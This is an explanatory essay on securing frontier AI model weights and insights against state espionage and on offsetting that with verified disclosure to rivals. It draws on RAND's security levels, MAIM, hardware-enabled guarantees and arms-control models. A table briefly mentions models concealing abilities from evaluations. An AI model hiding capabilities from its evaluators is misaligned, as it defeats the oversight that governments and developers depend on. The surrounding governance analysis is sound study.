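# Securing frontier AI model weights while giving rival states verified information

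## What spies learn from AI laboratories, and why shutting them out may alarm a rival

Foreign spies steal AI technology, and they also tell their own government how far the other side has got. Much stronger security at the companies building the most capable systems would stop both the theft and the reporting, and some strategists worry about what a powerful government might do once it can no longer see into a programme it fears. The proposal for stronger security is paired with one for verified disclosure, which means officially giving a rival information about an AI programme and some means to check it. This would offset the danger by giving the rival some of what its spies used to find. Arms-control treaties have long done something similar for missiles and warheads.

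### Models, weights, compute and evaluations

The AI systems at issue are *frontier models*, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines them as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. Developers train such a model with software that processes enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. These numbers are called *weights*. After training, they contain most of what the money, data and engineering produced, and they fit in a file of several terabytes.

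The cost figures RAND collected show why a thief would want a model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Prices have changed considerably since, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. The thief needs chips to run the model and must know its architecture (how its parts are arranged), which RAND thinks might be worked out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without its maker's restrictions and monitoring.

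*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the running time, times the share of full speed that the chips reach. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of full speed, would perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who learns how many chips a company has, and how long it used them on one job, can therefore estimate the scale of the training without seeing the model.

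Scale is only a proxy for what a model can do. To measure ability more directly, developers run *evaluations*, structured tests that range from school mathematics to dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. They also test unreleased models, so someone who sees the internal scores can learn what a company's models can do well before the public does.

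### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted the defences they recommended into five cumulative levels, SL1 to SL5, to give companies and governments a common standard. Each level is meant to counter a class of attacker, which RAND measures by people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Some of the measures |
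|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money and more access) | Few people with access to weights; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
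| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use; eight layers |

RAND is more cautious about its highest security level, SL5, than about the lower ones. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker (at SL2 and SL4, most of the operations), while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. Even SL4 leaves room for repeated attempts, because RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 standard operations a year. Suppose ten of them targeted a single laboratory in one year, and the laboratory had a 95% chance of defeating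 each, independently of the others. The probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%, and over two such years it would exceed 60%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a determined state would probably keep some view into an SL4 laboratory.

The specialists disagreed about how much the higher security levels can achieve. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, no rival capable of such an operation will ever be shut out, and the danger that disclosure is meant to offset hardly arises between the United States and China.

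### Capability information and warning information

Spies can take different kinds of information from an AI laboratory. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, describes a Google engineer who left the company with more than 500 documents on chip design. Those documents are *capability information*, which helps its holder build or run AI. In an October 2026 case, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Prosecutors also allege that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A recorder can pick up anything, but the alleged searches concern plans and people. That is *warning information*, from which a state can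 learn how advanced a rival's AI is, how fast it is moving and what it is for, but not how to build it.

The table sorts the main things a spy could take from a frontier laboratory.

| Item | What a rival state learns | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself, ready to run; by testing the copy, also how capable it is | Both |
| Training code | How to build a similar model, given chips and data | Capability |
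| Algorithmic insights | How to get more out of the same chips; also that a competitor has found a shortcut | Both |
| Chip counts | How large a training run the competitor could attempt | Warning |
| Run schedules | When a new model is due and, with chip counts, roughly how large it will be | Warning |
| Internal test scores | What unreleased models can do, dangerous tasks included | Warning |
| Leaders' intentions | Whether the programme aims at products, weapons or outright dominance | Warning |

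Some of these marks depend on how much detail is obtained. A test score alone serves only as a warning, but the full record of a model's answers can also be used to train another model. A saboteur could also use run schedules to decide when to strike.

Algorithmic insights need the most care. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, defines them as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code and others fit into a few sentences, but an insight's size seems to have little connection to its value. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture under today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Unlike weights, which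 have to be stored on a server, insights are found in documents, code, slides and people's heads, so the report gives them a separate scale, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. The experts consulted for the report ranked human spying as the leading threat.

A thief who steals a model's weights can run that model at once. A stolen insight helps only with models he trains later, but he can apply it to all of them if he has the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned this method before it was published could have used it to make every later model more useful.

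Learning about a laboratory's algorithmic insights also gives a rival state warning of its progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year and that better algorithms add a roughly threefold gain, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. An intelligence service that could only count chips would miss the algorithmic gain, and after two years its estimate of effective compute would be too low by a factor of nine. That error is an upper bound, since other researchers publish or rediscover many insights and the service could correct for the average trend. Still, a nervous government would want to know about a secret jump in efficiency, which satellite pictures of data centres will not show.

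Some leaks don't require spies. In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of drawing billions of tokens out of American models since late 2024, through millions of ordinary requests, and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of this. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation. Any government can also use public access to test a released model for itself, so it needs spies or official disclosure only to warn it about what a company has not released and what the company intends to do next.

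### From blindness to attack

The fear that links security to war runs in four steps.

1. A laboratory, perhaps with its government's help, raises its security until foreign agents lose their access to its staff, messages and machines.
2. The rival government no longer knows how capable the newest models are, how quickly they improve or what their owners want them for.
3. Its planners fill the gap with the worst case that the remaining evidence allows, because underestimating a decisive weapon looks costlier to them than overestimating one.
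4. Sabotage or attack begins to look safer than waiting, since waiting could mean facing an opponent whom they can no longer resist.

Step 4 describes a *preventive attack*, which uses sabotage or force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that seems imminent. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that governments and serious people consider preventive attacks under such pressure, though neither case led to one.

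Both cases come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that echoes the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state's bid for sole dominance in AI threatens every other state, whether the bid succeeds or its makers lose control of the system. Rivals will therefore threaten sabotage, ranging from covert interference with a training run to missile strikes on data centres, and the threat should deter such bids because data centres are fairly easy to damage. The three think the AI powers are already in this position. In their view, keeping it stable requires clearly communicated escalation ladders, data centres far from cities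 and some transparency into those data centres.

MAIM depends on spying. A government's threat to sabotage aggressive AI projects works only if that government can tell them from ordinary ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to do so through espionage. They also want model weights strongly protected against terrorists and other rogue actors. RAND places well-resourced terrorist groups in its third class of attacker, so a laboratory at SL3 could keep terrorists out while great powers could still spy on it. SL5 is meant to keep out great powers too, which would block the spying that MAIM relies on.

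The first of the four steps has not happened so far. Step 2 overstates how much a rival would lose sight of, because the rival would keep its satellites and its estimates of chip supply and lose only the inside view of test scores, schedules and intentions. The opposite of step 3 is also plausible. Planners who cannot see a programme cannot tell what to hit or whether hitting it would work, so they might hold back. Formal models of when a state attacks bear on both.

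### How much a top state can still see

The newest assessment dates from 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three (SL3) of a five-level scale, presumably RAND's. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives frontier companies much the same rating. SL3 defences are designed to stop criminals and insiders, so on either account these companies' defences were not designed to stop the intelligence services of a major power.

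Reports from inside the companies fit that rating. In an account carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had raised security concerns since before late 2022, and that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source says it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. At Anthropic, outsiders got into the internal messaging system in under 12 hours, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a report by the American outlet Vox. In the same article, a former OpenAI researcher says such messages can reveal how a company trains its models even if the intruder never gets access to the weights.

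It is harder to establish whether Chinese agents already work inside the laboratories. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* quotes Jacob Coxon, who did research at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September, as "90% sure" that they do. His estimate has no published evidence behind it, and he is arguing for mandatory background checks. Still, it would be surprising if no state had tried to place agents there.

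RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the top security level, was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In an undated essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the RAND framework's creators write that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They propose purpose-built, government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, and estimate that the United States would be years from protecting such systems even if it started tomorrow.

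Security will also improve in stages, and the order matters. Weights are easier to lock up because they are huge and can stay in one place. If the SL4 hardware limit let data out of the weight store at 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte file would take about 116 days. Test scores and run schedules are kept outside the weight store, in chat messages, slides and meeting notes, and a page of them takes up only a few kilobytes. A company could reach SL4 for its weights, stay at ISL2 for its insights (a combination Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use as an example) and leave a foreign intelligence service with much of the warning it has now. That arrangement would suit a rival worried about surprise fairly well, and it would suit the company too, as far as its weights are concerned.

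Security becomes harder to reconcile with a rival's need for information when a company protects its insights against states as well. The measures at ISL4 include strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships, review of publications and soundproofed rooms. They also include "canary traps", false information planted to expose a leaker, which would give a foreign service reason to doubt even the documents it did obtain. ISL5 adds a ban on remote work and perhaps living quarters on site. These measures are meant to keep know-how from slipping out in conversation, but conversation is also how outsiders learn that the last training run went well or that the leadership has changed its plans. No control on what researchers say over dinner can stop the know-how and let the news through. Protecting insights would therefore leave a rival much less informed than protecting weights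 would, and a laboratory that fears losing its methods to that rival has good reason to do it.

Secure data centres take years to build, so a rival would see this coming and might worry about losing its view of the laboratories well before it did. The delay also leaves time to arrange a substitute for the spies. Advocates of disclosure propose replacing much of the warning in the table with official information, including declared training runs and shared test results. But the most revealing items in the table are often those that would also help a rival catch up, and it is unclear whether official disclosure can give a rival the warning without also improving its capabilities.

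## The case for pairing strong security with verified disclosure

Several claims have to hold for the pairing of strong security with verified disclosure to work, and the writers who come closest to the proposal each defend only some of them. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. Spies in AI laboratories bring their government warning information as well as capability information.
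2. Security strong enough to keep a major power away from the capability information also cuts off most of the warning.
3. A major power that has lost its warning is more likely to sabotage or attack a rival's AI programme than one that can still follow its progress.
4. Officials can pass on the warning information without giving away capability information.
5. The rival can check enough of what it receives to rely on it.
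6. Disclosure costs the state that discloses less than the risk of attack that it removes.

Therefore a state that secures its laboratories against a rival should also give that rival verified warning information.

### Which claims have arguments behind them

It is well established that spies collect capability information. There is less evidence that they collect warning information, mainly the allegations against the OpenAI engineer and the general experience that intelligence services want to know a rival's plans. Few people would dispute that they collect it, though.

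Strong security deprives rivals of warning of advances only where a company protects its insights as well as its weights. Even then, rivals may learn of advances from the company's own publicity. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable mental work) will stay fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and profit from publicity. That assumption seems right for products but is less convincing for models that a company keeps for its own research or shares only with its government.

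Another contributor, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, makes the fullest case that a rival kept in the dark is dangerous. She argues that uncertainty, more than capability, leads states to miscalculate. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the *security dilemma*, in which a state takes steps to protect itself and frightens a neighbour who cannot tell them from preparations for attack. The neighbour arms in response, and may strike first. Kreps blames this kind of uncertainty for the crises between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962. Those crises had other causes too, so they are weak evidence for how much better information would have helped. Kreps wants AI development to move quickly and visibly to shorten the period of uncertainty, so her remedy isn't tighter security either.

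James Fearon, writing in the same collection, doubts that AGI would let any state escape nuclear retaliation, because a country could keep its submarines and mobile launchers hard to find, and even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that an enemy had smuggled in beforehand. If he is right, a government that has fallen behind in AI doesn't face conquest, so it has less to fear from not knowing what its rivals' AI can do. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government that can't see inside a rival's AI program may be the likeliest to believe something alarming. Mueller adds that fear alone does not lead a government to attack, because it must also expect the attack to succeed with consequences it could bear.

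Most of these writers assume, without showing it, that rivals can be warned about an AI capability without being given it. Kreps acknowledges that she assumes a moderate level of transparency, in which governments can observe test performance and training scale while companies keep their model designs and training data private. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, treats separating warning from capability as an unsolved research problem. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation fails for AI because of the transparency-security trade-off, in which any inspection close enough to prove compliance would also expose military and commercial secrets.

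A rival may not rely on official information. According to Mueller, reputations change slowly and foreign audiences focus on whatever confirms their suspicions, so when a government's words and actions differ, its actions count for more. An announcement alone would therefore do little to reassure a suspicious government.

None of these writers tries to quantify the comparison of costs in the final premise. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a major attack if the rival lacks the official information, *q* the chance if it has that information, *L* the damage from an attack and *C* the yearly cost of disclosure, including leaked know-how, a shorter lead and any help to saboteurs. Disclosure is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. With invented figures of 3% for *p*, 2% for *q* and $1 trillion for *L*, a government should accept costs of up to $10 billion a year. The result depends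 heavily on *p* − *q*, the amount by which disclosure reduces the risk, and there is no good estimate of it. The formula leaves out the effect of security on the risk of attack. If tighter security doubled the risk and disclosure did nothing to lower it, the sensible response would be less security or better defences.

The argument also gives a state a reason to disclose when its rival reveals nothing in return, because the danger comes from what the rival doesn't know. Governments are unlikely to see it that way. Kreps describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the state that opens up falls behind the one that stays closed, and she suggests moving in small steps that each side can verify. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (July 2026) argues that binding, enforceable agreements between the United States and China are "probably not possible right now", and that each country should reduce AI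 risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does. One-sided disclosure could fit that approach if a government came to see it as self-protection.

### Authors who want security and openness together

Brundage comes closest to pairing strong security with verified disclosure. He proposes a minimum standard of security for perhaps the five to ten most capable AI projects in the world, since neither the United States nor China wants terrorists or smaller states to steal their models. He also suggests that each country might want the other's AI to be secure even against its own attacks. He compares this to nuclear command systems, where the United States would like to be able to break into China's in a few situations but on the whole would rather they were secure. He adds that protecting AI may be so difficult that the two countries must either develop secure designs together, with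 open scientific testing, or both remain insecure.

Alongside this security standard, Brundage wants rivals to check one another through notice of major model releases or jumps in capability, visits to each other's research facilities, and joint work on AI safety. His reason for pairing security with openness differs from the one in the numbered argument. He wants security to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and verification to catch cheating on safety and security standards. He doesn't say that security would blind a rival, although he warns that a state might strike on incomplete information. His plan would still create that problem if fully carried out. If each country helped the other shut out spies, official channels would be each one's only remaining inside view of the other.

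*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and others, including Brundage, links security and openness in a different way. It calls the state that shows its compliance the *prover* and the state that checks it the *verifier*. One of its central proposals is a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, which both states inspect and guard and where each can have sensitive material tested. The main technical obstacle is that nobody has publicly shown how to make such a building secure enough. A prover won't send its most secret model to a place where a third country's hackers might copy it. On this view, close checking depends on strong security, which is a better practical reason for developing the two together than anything in the premises.

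The same report sorts possible AI agreements into five families, in which states transfer knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources, prepare for emergencies, or regulate how AI is developed and used. Verified disclosure falls mostly into the first family, which the report illustrates with sharing knowledge about AI risks. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify such agreements today, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk that the receiver misuses the knowledge. The receiver also has to establish that the knowledge is authentic and complete. Completeness seems much harder to establish, since it is easier for a state to show that a document is real than to show that no other documents exist.

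### Authors who want verification for other reasons

In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), Nora Ammann, a specialist at a British government research agency, and the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse start from the *assurance dilemma* rather than laboratory security. Two rivals might both prefer a limit on AI but still refuse it because neither can tell whether the other is keeping to it. They cite Vice President JD Vance, who told an interviewer that he didn't know whether the United States might pause AI development, because China might not pause.

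Ordinary inspections would not solve this, they argue, because a computation leaves no physical trace. A visitor to a data centre cannot tell what its chips have computed. Nuclear inspectors can calculate a *breakout time*, the time a state would need to make enough uranium for one bomb, and plan their visits around it. AI has no equivalent, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how more computing will improve a model.

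Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore build the check into the hardware, in a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs:

1. The parties agree on a rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a safety test that a model must pass before training continues.
2. Engineers add a secure processor that monitors what goes into and out of each AI chip.
3. The processor blocks any computation that breaks the rule. Because it does so on the spot, the chip's owner needn't send anyone a report of what the chip was computing.
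4. If someone tampers with the hardware, it disables itself.
5. The rule changes only when an agreed number of the parties sign off on an update, and the whole design is public, so that each party can examine it.

Under this design a rival learns almost nothing except that the rule held, so it protects capability information very well but is a poor replacement for spying. A government worried about a competitor's newest model would learn that the training run was under the limit, but not how good the model is. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse mention security only in passing, noting that such chips could require companies to encrypt any weights they export.

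Another argument for verification is that even if a state builds powerful AI first, its rival may build it later. An AI that could disrupt nuclear command systems even occasionally would be dangerous in the rival's hands, however good the leader's own AI was. To be safe, the leader therefore has to keep its rival's AI below some level of capability and verify that the rival has stopped there. The rival has the same reason to want verification of the leader's AI. This would take much more than warning information, because each state would need proof that the other isn't developing more capable AI anywhere in a large country. There has been very little research on how to get that proof.

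Hendrycks and colleagues also want transparency, but they expect threats to bring it about. A state that can credibly threaten to sabotage its rival's AI projects can demand inspections, and the rival has a reason to agree, because inspections show which data centres only run consumer services and should be left alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. More speculatively, they suggest using AI inspectors that would read the code and commands at a site and report only whether it complies, whereas a human inspector might learn or leak secrets. They also propose that states agree not to bury or fortify large data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles.

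Hendrycks and colleagues list verification as a source of information alongside spying, not as compensation for lost espionage. Strong laboratory security would weaken the leverage behind the inspections they propose, because it makes sabotage harder. A well-protected state therefore has fewer reasons to disclose under MAIM, whereas the pairing argument holds that strong security obliges a state to disclose.

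### Official substitutes for what spies report

The table takes each kind of warning that a spy could bring back and sets beside it something that officials could provide.

| What a spy reports | Official substitute | Who provides it, and how | How the rival checks it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable a stolen model is | Supervised tests of an unreleased model, with no copy handed over | The company, through a third-party evaluator | The evaluator runs its own tests, perhaps in a neutral data centre | Abilities that the tests miss or the model conceals |
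| A secret gain in efficiency | The training compute needed to reach a given test score, compared with a year earlier | The company tells its government, which makes a declaration | Roughly, by comparing declared compute with test results | The method itself, and ideas not yet in use |
| Chip counts | Number, type and location of advanced chips | The state, by declaration and inspection | Satellite pictures, power use, sales records, site visits | Chips in other countries or under another owner's name; what the chips compute |
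| Run schedules | Notice of large training runs and major new models | The company tells its government, which uses a hotline | Power use at declared sites; later, records from the chips | Runs spread over many small sites; exact dates |
| Internal test scores | Results on an agreed list of dangerous tasks | The company or an evaluator, by publication or through governments | The evaluator repeats the tests | Models that the company never submits |
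| Leaders' intentions | Pledges, published doctrine, visible differences between military and civilian AI | The government, in declarations, talks and mutual visits | Mostly by watching what the state does | Private plans and changes of mind |

Several of these substitutes have advocates. Kreps suggests published evaluations and signs of computing activity such as energy use. Brundage suggests notice of new models and *compute accounting*, in which a state explains its use of computing power until the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", is small enough to ignore. The entry on intentions draws on Vaynman and Volpe, who propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that gives military AI systems distinct hardware, safety protocols or digital watermarks, so that outsiders can tell them from civilian ones. That would show what a system is for but would reveal little about what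 a government intends to do once it is ahead. None of these writers offers a substitute for news of a secret gain in efficiency, and the table's entry for that is only a guess.

Much of the table also depends on claims about computation. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside a data centre, though they expect five years of serious effort would make it possible. Outsiders can fairly easily check a declared number of chips but not a declared training run. An early version of the pairing could therefore give a rival good information on buildings and chips, some on tests, and little it could trust about work in progress, which is unfortunately what inside sources are best placed to report.

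Timing is another difficulty. Brundage warns that the strategic picture in AI could change within weeks or months, so an annual declaration, which might be enough for missiles, would be out of date for most of the year. The rival would need notice before a large run or soon after it began, but more exact notice would be more useful to a saboteur. Giving a range of dates and a national total, without naming the site, would reduce that risk but make the notice harder to check.

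Even perfect warning information would replace only part of what espionage provides, because it would not include the technology itself. Mueller notes that China's leaders might prefer to be "fast followers", letting American companies bear the cost of discovery, stealing the results and putting them to use faster. A government with that plan has little reason to attack the laboratories it is copying. Strong security would ruin the plan, and information about test scores would not restore it. The rival would then see that it was falling behind and had lost its means of catching up.

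So the pairing may need a third element, a share of the benefits for the rival. Brundage mentions early access to commercial products, and Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest subsidised use of the best models for states that agree not to build their own. Mueller's general advice is to make rewards continuous and conditional on good behaviour, since a one-time reward gives the other side no reason to keep its word afterwards. A government that expects a slow contest might accept access to a rival's systems, but one that believes AGI will decide the balance of power probably wouldn't, because the rival could cut off that access.

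### Resilient Equilibrium: reassuring a rival while hiding from it

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes Resilient Equilibrium, a more recent alternative to MAIM that combines openness and concealment. He rejects MAIM because he thinks its threat isn't credible. In his view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither could know when to strike.

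His strategy has four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and Washington would be open about its posture and show restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on AI in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so as not to fall far behind. The last element, which he considers the most important, is resilience, which includes defending society against AI-enabled attacks and hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to work.

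Mazarr proposes openness about doctrine and intentions, which a rival can check least, but doesn't propose telling China how many chips American companies have or how their unreleased models perform. Hiding the infrastructure would also block the view from satellites, which even the tightest laboratory security leaves in place. If both countries adopted the strategy, each would try to learn everything about the other's programme while concealing its own, and any success at hiding would defeat the other side's intelligence gathering. Mueller argues that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. He also observes that many protective measures, such as spare capacity, threaten nobody, so the conflict lies mainly in the hiding.

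Mazarr could answer that hiding does little harm, because he expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to arrive through a thousand small steps and unevenly across fields. No single concealed advance would then be decisive, and a rival could tolerate an incomplete view. This is plausible, and he reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual too. But if he is right, there is much less reason to fear a rival that cannot see the other side's progress, and so less need for disclosure. If one government starts to expect a sudden leap, however, which he concedes could happen, hidden data centres would look like the place where the leap was under way, and the rival could not learn what was inside them from a promise not to attack.

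Strong security and verified disclosure would fit together better if a state hid only what an attacker needs to know and showed what a worried government needs to know. Harack and colleagues describe a small data centre built inside a standard shipping container, which both sides would inspect at a shared facility. The owner would then move it to a location unknown to the verifier. Sensors and encrypted messages would let the verifier keep checking that nobody had opened the container and that its chips were following the rules.

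Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative and identify several weaknesses. A verifier could locate the containers by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when each container's sensors registered it. Broken chips would either reduce capacity or require a trip back to the inspection site.

They also sketch an arrangement for states that believe training AI shifts power between them more than using it does. Large training runs would stay in big data centres at known locations, and the hidden containers would only run finished models. A state that broke the agreement would expose its training sites to attack but keep much of its ability to use AI in a war, so neither side would gain much by striking first. The rule against training in containers would need constant checking, because 200 containers with 500 chips each would together hold 100,000 chips, and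 the report assumes that developers will learn to train models across scattered sites with little loss. Mazarr would also have to compromise. He wants nobody to be able to launch a successful first strike on American AI, but the training sites, the part of the programme that a rival fears most, would stay where the rival could see and hit them.

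## The case against disclosure: keep the secrets, or keep relying on spies

Critics could object to the pairing of security and disclosure for opposite reasons. Some would lock down American laboratories and tell China as little as possible, because information about a programme's progress may also help a rival catch up with it or attack it. Others doubt that official information can replace spying, since a government decides what to declare. Few of them address the pairing directly, so this section draws their objections from their writing on laboratory security, arms control and MAIM.

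### Lock the laboratories and say little

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for locking down American AI laboratories in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects that the methods these laboratories are developing could be worth as much to China as ten to a hundred times more computing power. He therefore thinks leaked methods are the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because a country far behind could use the copy to automate its own research and erase the American lead.

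Aschenbrenner values the lead partly because it allows caution. He argues that a country one or two years ahead has some time to make its systems safe, while a country one or two months ahead has none. He would accept security that slowed every American laboratory by 10%, because the United States would then keep nearly all of its progress instead of sharing it with China.

Anyone who accepts these estimates will see disclosure as a threat to the lead. But Aschenbrenner is worried about a race between rivals that are nearly level, while combining weight security with disclosure is meant to address the danger from a rival that has fallen behind and can't see by how much. Widening the lead reduces the first danger and may increase the second.

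Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about excessive government secrecy, also thinks openness has limits here. His *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the law should require AI companies to publish their safety tests and plans. Arnold argues that such disclosure does nothing to stop Chinese spies or saboteurs, and that laboratories working towards AGI are more like private nuclear facilities than drug companies. He would leave low-risk models almost alone, require safety tests and transparency for the middle tier, and have the government treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

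Arnold's tiers would make the most powerful models the least visible, though these are the ones a rival government would most want to know about. He considers what China might steal or break, but not how its leaders would react to losing sight of these models. But his scheme doesn't rule out pairing security with disclosure. A government that controls its companies' secrets can still share some of them with another government, and it may be better placed to do so than one that has to ask each company for its test results.

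### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by Vaynman and Andrew Coe, another political scientist, makes a stronger argument for saying little and gives the fullest account of the transparency-security trade-off. Arming is expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), and two rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing on the balance of power that arming would produce. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely do this because inspectors with enough access to rule out cheating would also learn things that help their own side in a war. Fear of cheating can't fully explain it, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

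In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. In each period, A either offers B a settlement or takes some costly action against it, which could be war, limited strikes, covert interference, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Sabotaging a data centre would also count. If B arms in secret, A detects it with some probability, which is higher when B lets inspectors in than when A relies only on its spies and satellites.

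A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the *transparency requirement*, A must be likely enough to notice B cheating that B doesn't find it worthwhile. Under the *security requirement*, inspections mustn't reveal so much that A would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

A hypothetical example shows how the requirements can be incompatible. Suppose the disputed issues are worth 100 in total to the two states over the long run, and each state values the next period at 90% of the present one. Conflict now would destroy 10, leaving 60 for A and 30 for B. If B had a new weapon, conflict would leave it with 70 instead. Each period of secret work on the weapon lowers B's payoff by 1 and has a one-in-five chance of success.

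Cheating for one period then offers B an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × (70 − 30) − 1, or 6.2. But B risks losing its reward for keeping the deal, which is worth at most 10, the damage that the deal avoids. B loses that reward if the weapon succeeds, because A then finds out, or if the work fails but A detects it. With a detection probability of *t*, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 10, which equals the expected gain when *t* is about 61%. If A's spies would catch the work only 30% of the time, a deal needs inspectors.

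Suppose inspections also improve A's prospects in a conflict, at B's expense, by a fixed amount for every ten percentage points they add to detection. The table shows the results of the model's two conditions under this assumption.

| Chance that A's spies alone detect arming | What inspections add to A's value from conflict, per 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection before A would rather attack | Result |
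|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 66% | 92% | Deal possible |
| 30% | 1.5 | 80% | 51% | No deal |
| 10% | 0.5 | 68% | 72% | Deal barely possible |
| 0% | 0.5 | 70% | 62% | No deal |

In the second row, inspections reveal three times as much information useful in a conflict, and no level of inspection satisfies both states. The minimum level of detection needed to deter B also rises because A now has a better alternative to the deal. A must therefore get more out of the deal, which leaves less to reward B.

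The last two rows matter more for the pairing. The inspections are as harmless, point for point, as in the first row, but better security keeps A's spies from learning much. Inspectors must then do almost all of the detecting, and what they reveal adds up until the deal fails. So a laboratory that shuts out spies may make inspections both more necessary and harder to accept. Coe and Vaynman don't draw this conclusion, which assumes that everything else stays constant. A state without good intelligence would probably also fight less effectively, which would give B more room to accept inspections. Still, the conclusion suggests settling the terms of disclosure before the spies lose their access.

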